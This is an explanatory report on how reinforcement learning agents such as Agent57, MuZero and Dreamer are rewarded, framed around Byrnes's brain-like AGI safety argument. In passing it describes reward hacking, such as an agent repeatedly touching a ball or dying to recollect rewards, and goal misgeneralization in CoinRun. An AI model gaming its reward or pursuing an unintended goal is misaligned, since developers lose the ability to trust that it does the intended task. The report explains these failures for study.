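# Reward Designs in Leading Model-Based and Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Agents, and What They Suggest About Brain-Like AGI

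## What is a reward function, and why does the choice matter for brain-like AGI?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, a piece of code or a trained model called the reward function takes in what has just happened and returns a number, which is the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by high rewards becomes more common. The reward function is usually a tiny part of the software, and the developer decides what goes into it.

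Reinforcement learning produced the programs that mastered Atari video games and Go in the 2010s. Some researchers expect a version of it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects as people do. One of them, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, studies "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical general AI built on learning principles similar to those of the human brain. Such a system would also have a reward function that someone would have to write.

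### The learning loop

An agent acts in an environment, which might be a board game, a video game or a simulated room. It receives an observation, such as the current screen image, which may show only part of the situation. In a maze, for example, the agent might see only the corridor ahead. The agent then picks an action, the environment changes, the reward function returns a number, and a new observation arrives. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that turns observations into actions.

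An agent that only ever took the biggest reward on offer at the present step would play terrible chess, where nothing pays until the end. Most algorithms therefore aim at the return, which adds up the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, defines it in this way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one path gives rewards of 0, 2 and then 10. Its return is 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9. Another path gives 5 at once and nothing afterwards, so its return is 5 and the agent does better on the slow path. If the developer lowers γ to 0.5, the slow path's return falls to 0 + 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the agent does better on the quick path. Discounting also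 favours reaching the same reward sooner. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away.

### What one sign can do

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has a very simple reward function. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, with no reward for captures or strong positions along the way. The program was given the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move, plus a single number, v, that estimated the final score. A search procedure explored possible continuations and favoured moves that led to high v. After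 each game, training adjusted the network to bring v closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the search's preferred moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times without a loss.

Suppose a developer swaps the rewards, so that a loss gives +1 and a win gives −1. The network, search and self-play stay the same, but v now learns to estimate how likely a position is to end in defeat, and the search favors moves that make defeat more likely. Training therefore makes the program an expert at losing. Losing takes skill here because the opponent is a copy of the same program and is also playing to lose.

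The learning algorithm depends little on what it is used for. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies of the same algorithm to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using the same settings with one small exception.

### Reward, value and goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent's reward, its values and its goal are different things, though they sound like the same thing in everyday speech.

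AlphaZero's v is a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation. Murphy illustrates the difference between value and reward with a column of five cells. The agent moves up or down, and the episode ends at either end of the column. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the three middle cells have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting upwards from the bottom. Moving between these three cells gives no reward, but the agent can reach the bottom cell by moving towards higher values.

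The developer supplies the reward function, but the agent has to learn its value function, often through temporal difference learning. After each step, the algorithm compares the value it had predicted with the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the new situation, then moves the prediction part of the way towards that sum. The difference between the sum and the original prediction is the reward prediction error.

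In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that an agent that plans generally judges a plan by its learned value function, since the reward comes only after the agent acts. In his example, the brain's reward function would score taking an addictive drug as good, but many people refuse the drug because they foresee becoming addicted and don't want to. Some opioid users take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as in effect editing their own reward function to match their values.

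A goal is what the trained agent pursues, including in new situations. Two goals can earn identical rewards throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent tended to miss the coin and run on to the end, apparently because it had learned to move right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even when the reward function has no errors.

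A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the training levels but kept the reward the same. Placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere. A developer's reward function is therefore good evidence about what an agent comes to pursue, but it is not enough on its own to identify the agent's goal.

### What developers can pay for

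The most direct choice is a task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, which the agent receives for an outcome the developer wants, such as winning, scoring points in a game, or completing an errand. Its usual weakness is that it is sparse. If almost every situation gives zero reward, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a reward, and so have nothing to learn from.

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards that lead towards the distant goal. However, Murphy notes that a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Getting high reward in a way the developer did not intend is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this side effect. The developer assigns every situation s a score Φ(s), for instance for closeness to the ball,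 and gives the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The agent then gains reward by approaching the ball and loses about as much by backing off, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Over a whole game the extra rewards add up to a constant, so they don't change which policy is best. Shaping without this structure isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Intrinsic reward does not depend on the task. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes it as reward derived from the agent's history with its environment and its current model of that environment. A basic version gives a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given situation. Curiosity rewards are intrinsic rewards for novelty, prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, and Agent57 used a well-known one. Empowerment is also an intrinsic reward.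 It rewards the agent for being in states where its actions can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. Developers often add an intrinsic reward to a task reward when the task reward is sparse.

Plenty of what shapes an agent is not reward at all:

- Human demonstrations show the agent useful behaviour that it might never find by itself.
- A curriculum decides which tasks or environments it trains on next. The placement of the coin in CoinRun shows how much the choice of environments can matter.
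- Pretraining, for example on text or video, gives a network knowledge and habits before any reward arrives.

How agents were trained matters when comparing them. An agent that explores well without a curiosity reward may have learned to do so from people, or its curriculum may have put every new skill just within reach.

### Learning with and without a world model

A model-free agent updates its policy or value function directly from experience, without predicting what the environment will do next. This can take an enormous number of attempts, which is a problem when attempts are slow or expensive. A model-based agent also uses a world model, which predicts what follows from each action and usually the resulting reward. The agent can then plan before acting or practise in imagined experience. AlphaZero also planned ahead, but it didn't need to learn a model because its developers gave it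 the rules of the game. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that hasn't been invented yet, with a learned policy that proposes actions and a learned value function that assesses them. Agents with learned world models are therefore the existing systems most similar to the one he has in mind.

### The brain as a learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, an online series he still revises, argues that the human brain already works roughly like this. The instalment *Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is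 mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution hardwired most of it, and among other jobs it supplies the rewards. Its reward function consists of innate drives, such as hunger, pain and probably curiosity. A goal such as getting out of debt arises from these drives together with everything a person has learned about money.

On Byrnes's account, squirrels and humans run broadly similar learning algorithms but live differently partly because their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining status for humans. Byrnes calls this example oversimplified. As with AlphaZero, the same algorithm can produce different experts depending on what it is rewarded for.

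A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls this picture of the brain "far from validated in its details" but cites some anatomical evidence for it. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specialised instructions in those regions and left the cortex as a more uniform learning machine.

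Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. The case in favour rests largely on dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward, did not change their firing after an expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. This pattern matches a reward prediction error. Later experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in rats and triggered learning that would not otherwise have occurred. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), Schultz still holds that these neurons carry an error signal suited to reinforcement learning.

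However, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review evidence that many dopamine neurons do not behave as the temporal difference account predicts, and that dopamine can drive learning without reward. They expect researchers either to improve the account significantly or to abandon it. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, directly tested one of its assumptions by playing mice a short tone followed by sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the short gaps needed 94 pairings on average to learn the link, and mice with the long gaps needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard models assume that animals learn from each pairing, and therefore predict that more pairings per hour should produce faster learning, which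 did not happen here.

Researchers also disagree about where reward comes from. In textbooks, it usually comes from the environment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead defines reward as the reduction of a bodily drive, such as the distance between the body's current state and its ideal one. This is closer to the view of Byrnes, who also places the reward function inside the animal.

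Much of this dispute is about the exact learning rule, and Byrnes's picture can accommodate considerable revision to that rule. It needs built-in circuits that mark some outcomes as good or bad, and learning that follows those marks. The findings on learning without reward challenge his picture more directly, though Byrnes already allows that the Learning Subsystem also learns in other ways.

### The prediction and the evidence

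Byrnes predicts that developers who have a working brain-like learner will, by default, give it a curiosity drive and rewards for whatever they want done, such as raising a company's bank balance. He expects them to leave out the social drives that underlie sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, because nobody yet knows how the brain implements them and a system can be capable without them. He argues that the resulting AI would have no concern for human welfare.

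The prediction applies only if AGI comes from this kind of learner, and the Asterisk essay notes that developers do not build large language models this way. If language models reach AGI first, Byrnes's picture of the brain is much less relevant to AI safety.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the available evidence comes from the rewards developers chose for earlier agents. This report considers prominent agents that were among the most capable of their kind when they appeared, and whose developers described the rewards in enough detail to check. They include Agent57, which plays Atari games; MuZero and the Dreamer series, which learn world models; XLand, AdA and SIMA 2, which involve many varied tasks in virtual worlds; and several agents that play Minecraft.

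This selection is biased toward agents that did well on benchmarks, since those tend to become prominent, and game benchmarks usually come with a score that developers can use as the reward with little thought. It also omits secret commercial systems. A published reward function shows what developers did, but often not why. A team that left social drives out of an Atari agent may have judged them unhelpful or too hard to build, or may never have considered them because Atari games give the agent no one to interact with socially.

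## What was Agent57 rewarded for?

Agent57 is a model-free agent from DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. It received two rewards: the points it won in the game, and a curiosity reward for reaching situations that were new to it. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used test set. ("Deep" means it learns with large neural networks.) Its curiosity reward came from the same group's earlier agent, Never Give Up, which used a novelty measure developed at OpenAI.

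### Games in which random play finds nothing

The test set consists of Atari 2600 games. The agent receives the screen image and chooses among up to 18 joystick and button actions. Its task reward is the game's score.

In Breakout, an agent that moves at random soon hits a brick with the ball and earns a point, so it can start learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a dungeon full of traps and enemies and may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. Early points are similarly hard to earn in Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture. Random play averages 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge and −229 in Pitfall!, compared with human benchmarks of 4,753 and 6,464.

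Random exploration quickly becomes less likely to succeed as the required sequence of actions gets longer. If a game required one exact sequence of ten actions, with 18 choices each time, a random player would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are less strict, but R2D2, the DeepMind agent that Never Give Up and Agent57 build on, learns from game points alone and scored about zero in Pitfall!.

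### Novelty as prediction error

A simple curiosity reward gives the agent 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works in a small maze but not on video game screens, because exactly the same image rarely appears twice.

Another approach is to train a network to predict the next screen and give the agent a reward equal to the network's error, which tends to be high in unfamiliar places. The error is also high wherever the outcome is random, so the agent could watch television static and collect reward forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

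Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided predicting the future at all. They used two networks. The target network, g, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers. The predictor network, ĝ, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to reproduce those numbers. The curiosity reward is the predictor's error, the squared distance between the two lists:

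err(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The predictor has trained on familiar screens, so its error there is small. The target always produces the same numbers for the same screen, so none of the error comes from chance. To check that the error shrinks with familiarity, the researchers trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error was on new images of it.

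In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given only this curiosity reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With game points added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. The curiosity reward measures novelty rather than progress, so it jumped when the agent picked up an object, but also when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

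Burda and colleagues also treated the two rewards differently at "game over". They let the curiosity return continue into the next game, because a player who dies while trying to reach a secret room can still enjoy finding it next time. They ended the return for game points at "game over", because otherwise the agent might have found an easy reward near the start and repeatedly died on purpose to collect it again.

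### How Never Give Up computes its reward

Random network distillation rewards the agent less for visiting a place as the place becomes familiar. Eventually the agent has no incentive to go back, even if an unexplored corridor leads off from there. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) added a second, short-term measure of novelty that resets at the start of every episode, or play-through of the game.

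The calculation begins with an embedding network, f, which condenses each screen into a short list of numbers. During training, f processes two successive screens, and a small network h guesses from the results which action the agent took between them:

p(a | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = h(f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁))

Here p is the probability that h assigns to action a. Training adjusts both networks to make the true action more probable. The position of the player's character helps predict the action and passing traffic does not, so f comes to encode mainly what the agent can control. The researchers found that in Montezuma's Revenge, a simple classifier could recover the character's position from f's output to within about a tenth of the range. It got the room wrong a little over 20% of the time, compared with 96% by chance.

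The agent keeps these outputs in an episodic memory, which starts empty in each episode. At every step it finds the ten stored entries nearest to the current one and computes a similarity K for each:

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

In this formula d is the distance between the two entries, d_m² is a running average of squared distances to near neighbours, and ε is a small constant. An identical entry has a similarity of 1, and an entry at a typical distance has a similarity close to 0. The ten similarities then give the episodic novelty score:

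r_episodic = 1 / (√(K₁ + … + K₁₀) + c)

The sum approximates a visit count, so the score is a smoothed version of 1/√n. The constant c, set to 0.001, keeps the score finite when nothing in memory is similar.

Random network distillation supplies the lifelong part. The algorithm compares the current error with its running mean μ and standard deviation σ, and multiplies the episodic score by the result, within limits:

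α = 1 + (err(x) − μ) / σ

r_curiosity = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The multiplier can therefore raise the episodic score up to fivefold but never reduce it. Finally, the agent's total reward adds curiosity to game points:

r = r_game + β × r_curiosity

The developers choose β, which sets how much curiosity counts. Its highest value in Never Give Up was 0.3.

### A new room and an old one

Suppose the agent enters a room it has never seen, and its ten nearest memories all lie at a typical distance, so d²/d_m² is 1 for each. With ε at 0.001, each K is about 0.001 and their sum is about 0.01. The square root of that is 0.1, and the episodic score is about 1/0.101, or 9.9. If the random network error is two standard deviations above its mean, α is 3 and the curiosity reward is 29.7. Multiplying this by 0.3 gives the 8.9 that the agent receives.

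Later in the same episode, the agent returns to a spot where it has already spent some time. Ten stored entries are now nearly identical to the current one, so each K is 1 and the score is 1/(√10 + 0.001), or 0.32. If the place is also familiar from earlier episodes, α is at its minimum of 1, and the agent receives 0.09.

| Situation | Episodic score | Lifelong multiplier | Added reward (β = 0.3) |
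|---|---|---|---|
| Room never seen before | 9.9 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Familiar room, first visit this episode | 9.9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Spot already well covered this episode | 0.32 | 1 | 0.09 |

The middle row is the reason for the agent's name. A room the agent has visited in a thousand earlier episodes still gives a reward on the first visit in a new episode, so the agent keeps crossing known territory and can reach whatever lies beyond it. The reward drops quickly if the agent stands still, because a single near-identical entry in memory cuts the episodic score from 9.9 to about 1.

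(The example leaves out a small step that treats very close entries as identical. The paper is also inconsistent about ε: its text gives 0.001 but its list of settings gives 0.0001, which would raise the score for a new room to about 31.)

Going through a door with a key in Montezuma's Revenge earns 300 points, far more than any of these bonuses. But the door may be hundreds of steps away, while the agent gets the curiosity reward at every step.

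### What curiosity did without the score

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the curiosity reward by itself in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same image twice. With the trained embedding, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as possible before backtracking to unexplored ones. With an untrained embedding, or with random network distillation alone, it learned only to avoid the walls, because touching them ended the episode. It could earn reward for novelty by moving back and forth between two squares while the colours changed. So random network distillation removes one version of the noisy-TV problem, but it can still fail when irrelevant new images keep appearing.

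In Atari games, a curiosity reward sometimes led to good play. An agent trained with this reward and no game reward scored 383 in Breakout, where the human benchmark is 30.5, because it learned to keep the ball in play and so kept seeing new arrangements of bricks. In Pong, the same curiosity reward produced a score of −8.4, compared with a human benchmark of 14.6.

This is a problem for a reward designed never to fade. An agent with a fixed β of 0.3 lost at Pong, scoring −9.4, even though it also received game points. Never Give Up therefore trained 32 policies in a single network, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3, and reported the scores of the β = 0 policy, which learned from game points only. That policy benefited from the others mainly because they shared network weights. With 32 policies, the Pong score rose to 19.6.

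In Pitfall! the agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 rooms before its first reward. It averaged 8,400 points, where earlier agents without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features had failed to score. Removing the lifelong multiplier lowered the Montezuma's Revenge score from 10,400 to 3,000 but hardly changed the Pitfall! score.

Across all 57 Atari games, Never Give Up beat the human benchmark on 51, one fewer than plain R2D2. It divided its playing time among the 32 policies the same way in every game, whether or not the exploratory ones helped.

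### What Agent57 changed

Agent57 kept the Never Give Up reward. Its developers changed how the agent learned from that reward and how much the reward counted in each game.

They began with the value function. In Never Give Up, one network had to estimate the combined value of game points and curiosity for all 32 policies. The two rewards can differ greatly in size and frequency, which made learning unstable. Agent57 estimates them with two separate networks and then adds the results:

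Q = Q_game + β × Q_curiosity

Q is the value of taking a given action in a given situation. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues proved that this split leads in principle to the same best policy, but it made a large difference in practice.

The researchers illustrated the problem with a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. A policy with β = 0 should walk straight to the coin. A very curious policy should visit every other square and avoid the coin, since taking the coin would prevent it from finding anything new. As the researchers increased the maximum β, the single network increasingly failed to learn the straight walk. With two networks, the agent learned both behaviours over a much wider range of maximum β values.

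The second change was to the discount factor γ. Each of Agent57's 32 policies has its own pair of β and γ. The most curious policy uses a γ of 0.99 and the least curious one uses 0.9999. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, and at 0.9999 it keeps about 90% of its value. A curious policy can use a low γ because curiosity rewards come at every step, but a policy that learns from rare game points needs a higher γ so that distant rewards still count.

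Agent57 also has a bandit, a simple algorithm that chooses repeatedly among several options and learns which ones pay best. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) At the start of each episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies to play it. When the episode ends, the bandit receives the total game score, undiscounted and with no curiosity reward included. About half the time it picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

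average recent score + 1/√(number of recent tries)

The second term gives rarely tried policies another chance. The averages cover only recent episodes, the last 160 for the copies of the agent that gather experience, because a policy that did badly earlier in training may have improved since. A separate bandit with a longer window chooses the policy for the final evaluation.

### The score decides how much curiosity to use

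Agent57 therefore had two layers of reward. Most of its policies learned from game points plus curiosity, but the bandit that chose among them learned from game points alone, so it chose a curious policy less often if that policy did not lead to points. Agent57's developers had already applied a similar test by hand when they chose the settings for Never Give Up, including the maximum β. They counted how many of eight trial games the agent played better than the human benchmark.

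Whether curiosity fell during training depended on the game. In Hero, the best-scoring policy generally had a high β and a low γ throughout. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, Agent57 started with curious, short-sighted policies and later moved to more far-sighted ones that gave more weight to the score. In Skiing, it quickly settled on a very high γ.

The developers, then, used curiosity to get points, but for the policies it was also an end in itself. The most curious policy in the coin room avoids the coin because it gets more reward from novelty. Something similar happened in Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point and resets the game, while wandering keeps producing new positions. Never Give Up scored about as badly there as a random player, and separate value networks brought the score close to the maximum.

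Agent57 partly fits Byrnes's prediction because its developers combined a task reward with a curiosity reward. But Byrnes thinks curiosity is probably an innate drive and a permanent part of the brain's reward function, whereas Agent57 adjusted how much curiosity counted, using a process that didn't count curiosity as a reward.

### All 57 games

Researchers usually convert Atari scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%:

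(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Pitfall!, for example, Agent57 averaged 18,756 points, a human-normalized score of 284%. The benchmark reflects average human play, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate what people can do. The table shows their main comparison, which includes the world-model agent MuZero.

| Agent | Curiosity reward | Games above human benchmark | Median score |
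|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | Yes | 57 | 1,933% |
| R2D2 with bandit | No | 54 | 2,358% |
| R2D2 | No | 52 | 1,936% |
| Never Give Up | Yes | 51 | 1,360% |
| MuZero | No | 51 | 2,382% |

The most informative row is R2D2 with a bandit, which has no curiosity reward and whose bandit chooses only among discount factors. It scored below the human benchmark on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, three games with very sparse rewards, while Agent57 beat the benchmark on all three. But R2D2 with a bandit scored higher than Agent57 on 44 of the 57 games, though sometimes only slightly. The two agents differ in more than curiosity, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that curiosity was decisive in a few games and often unnecessary or mildly harmful in the rest.

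Skiing was the last game on which Agent57 passed the human benchmark, and curiosity contributed little to that result. The player must ski through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds. All the reward comes at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its much earlier moves added to its time. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. R2D2 with a bandit also passed the benchmark on Skiing, with a slightly better score than Agent57.

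The researchers removed Agent57's components one at a time on ten difficult games:

- Without separate value networks, average performance fell by more than 20%, with scores capped at 100% per game so that a few huge scores could not hide failures.
- Without the bandit (and with a shorter training window), the agent scored −19,818 in Skiing, worse than random play at −17,098.
- Halving the length of the stretches of play on which the network trained, from 160 steps to 80, reduced the Solaris score from about 44,200 to 17,300.

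Only the curiosity reward could get the agent to the first points in Pitfall!. Going from Never Give Up's 51 games to 57 also required these other changes, none of which altered the reward function.

### Simpler and faster successors

DeepMind compared two of its 2022 agents with Agent57. One used a simpler curiosity reward, and the other kept Agent57's curiosity reward but learned much faster.

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, dropped both the episodic memory and the bandit. Their agent has a world model but does not plan with it. The model takes in what the agent has seen so far and the actions it takes next, and predicts an encoded version of each future screen. A slowly updated copy of the model's own encoder supplies the correct answers. The total prediction error for a screen, ℓ, then becomes the curiosity reward:

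r_curiosity = max(ℓ/σ − μ, 0)

Here σ is a running standard deviation of the errors, and μ is the running mean of the errors after they are divided by σ. Subtracting the mean leaves only the larger errors, so the agent concentrates on whatever its model currently predicts worst. The error also trains the model, so each reward tends to disappear as the model improves.

On ten Atari games that are especially hard to explore, the standard version of BYOL-Explore came close to the human benchmark on average, and a version that trained on longer sequences beat the human benchmark on all ten. BYOL-Explore also attempted eight tasks in 3D rooms, where it had to handle objects in the right order to reach a large apple, the only task reward. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress on these tasks. Using one network for all eight tasks, BYOL-Explore did well on five and beat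 human players on four. Random network distillation failed to score on most of the eight.

That failure shows how the choice of curiosity reward affects what an agent explores. Random network distillation solved a task that mainly required moving around, but it failed on tasks that required using objects as tools. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting random features encourages agents to explore space, while predicting learned features also draws them to objects. Curiosity still worked best with a task reward. Without the apple's reward, their agent had some success on only two of the eight tasks. The researchers also note that their good results come from worlds with fairly predictable dynamics, so the noisy-TV problem may return in more random ones.

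MEME, a faster successor to Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*). That is about 75 days of continuous play per game, compared with 41 years for Agent57. The median speedup across games was a factor of 35, lower than the 200 in the paper's title, while Skiing improved by a factor of 721.

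MEME used the same curiosity reward as Agent57, but cut the maximum β from 0.3 to 0.1 and the number of policies from 32 to 16. Its bandit still learned from game points alone. Most of the speed came from better learning methods. For example, each stretch of play trained all 16 policies, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it. Another change limited how far the network's value estimates could drift in a single direction, which let the agent learn from its newest estimates without becoming unstable. With these improvements, MEME no longer needed the fully separate value networks that had been important to Agent57. Kapturowski and colleagues got similar results from a single network that estimated the combined value.

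After 200 million frames, MEME was above the human benchmark on 54 games and MuZero on 49. But MuZero had the higher median score, as it did when compared with Agent57. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye were again among the last games in which MEME passed the benchmark, even though it had a curiosity reward.

Later agents cannot improve on Agent57's record of 57 games out of 57. MEME left open whether one set of network weights could play all the games, since both it and Agent57 trained separately on each. Researchers have continued to work on the bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies random network distillation by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent. In 2026, researchers were still testing whether such rewards help outside a few hard games, and one of these tests compared 24 intrinsic rewards.

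## What do world-model agents such as MuZero and Dreamer learn from?

MuZero and Dreamer, the best-known agents with learned world models, both learn what to do from the reward that comes with the game or task. Their developers worked on predicting this reward and using the predictions to plan or practise, and did not add a curiosity reward. A related agent, Plan2Explore, runs the first Dreamer's learning algorithm on a curiosity reward, which its developers could later replace with a task reward.

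### MuZero predicts only what it needs for planning

For AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took away the rules of the game and had the agent learn a substitute. It consists of three connected networks:

- The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
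- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a probability for each action.

MuZero can use these networks to try out actions without playing them. Suppose it simulates two moves in a row in an Atari game, and the second network predicts rewards of 0 and 10. The third network gives the resulting state a value of 50. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the estimated return is 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. The search runs 50 such simulations per decision in Atari and 800 in board games, and it tries actions that look promising more often.

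Training compares the predictions with what happened next in recorded play. For each of the next few steps, it adds up three errors:

loss = error(observed reward, predicted reward) + error(return, predicted value) + error(search result, predicted policy)

(The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The targets for reward prediction are, in the paper's words, "simply the observed rewards", which are game points in Atari and the same −1, 0 and +1 as in AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. The return in the second term combines ten steps of real rewards with the search's estimate of everything after that, except in board games, where it is the final result.

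MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the screen image, so its hidden state can leave out details, such as decorative scenery, that don't help predict rewards, values or the results of its search.

MuZero explores by adding randomness to its choices. If the search spent 40 simulations on jumping and 10 on moving left, the agent jumps with a probability of 80% early in training. By the end of training, a sharper rule raises this to 99.6%. The randomness depends on the search, and the agent gets no bonus for entering a new room.

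In board games, MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules. On Atari games, its median human-normalized score was 2,041%, and it beat R2D2, an earlier model-free agent, on 42 of 57. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with R2D2's and removed the search. The altered agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, although the reward was the same.

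MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and 0.4 in Venture, where the human benchmark is 1,188. This is likely because rewards in these games are so sparse that MuZero's search finds only predicted rewards of zero, which it can't use to choose between actions. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all three games.

### Dreamer practises inside its own model

The first Dreamer agent, described in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), repeatedly acts in the environment and stores what happens, trains a world model on this stored experience, and trains its behaviour on imagined experience, meaning sequences that the world model generates.

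Dreamer's world model also compresses each image into a compact state and predicts the next state and the reward. Unlike MuZero's model, it learns to rebuild the image from that state as well. Hafner and colleagues argue that predicting rewards could be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that when data is limited and rewards are rare, a model is likely to improve if it also learns about what the agent sees.

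Two further networks learn from the imagined sequences. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of each state. Starting from a state in the stored experience, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and so on for a fixed number of steps (15 in later versions). The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the sequence to estimate the return R at each step:

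Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ₊₁ + λ × Rₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward and v is the critic's value. The setting λ, which is 0.95 in the second and third versions, makes the estimate rely mostly on the imagined rewards and a little on the critic at each step. At the last step, R is the critic's value, which stands in for all later rewards. The critic learns to predict R, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it. In the real environment, the actor picks actions directly, without searching ahead.

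The actor therefore learns from a prediction of the reward, which can be wrong. While developing the third version, Hafner's group noticed that an untrained reward predictor sometimes predicted large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. They solved this by setting the predictor's final layer to zero at the start of training. They also trained the critic partly on rewards from stored real experience, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

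The first Dreamer learned 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk, from images. It averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, compared with 786 for the best model-free agent after 100 million. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on Atari by learning its behaviour entirely inside a separately trained world model.

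All three versions of Dreamer took their reward from the environment but processed it differently. DreamerV3 appeared first as a preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), and then in Nature as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025).

| | Dreamer | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
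| Critic's output | One number | One number | Probabilities over a range of values |
| Scaling of returns for the actor | None | None | Division by their typical range |
| Exploration | Random noise added to actions | Entropy bonus, set separately for Atari and control tasks | One entropy bonus for everything |

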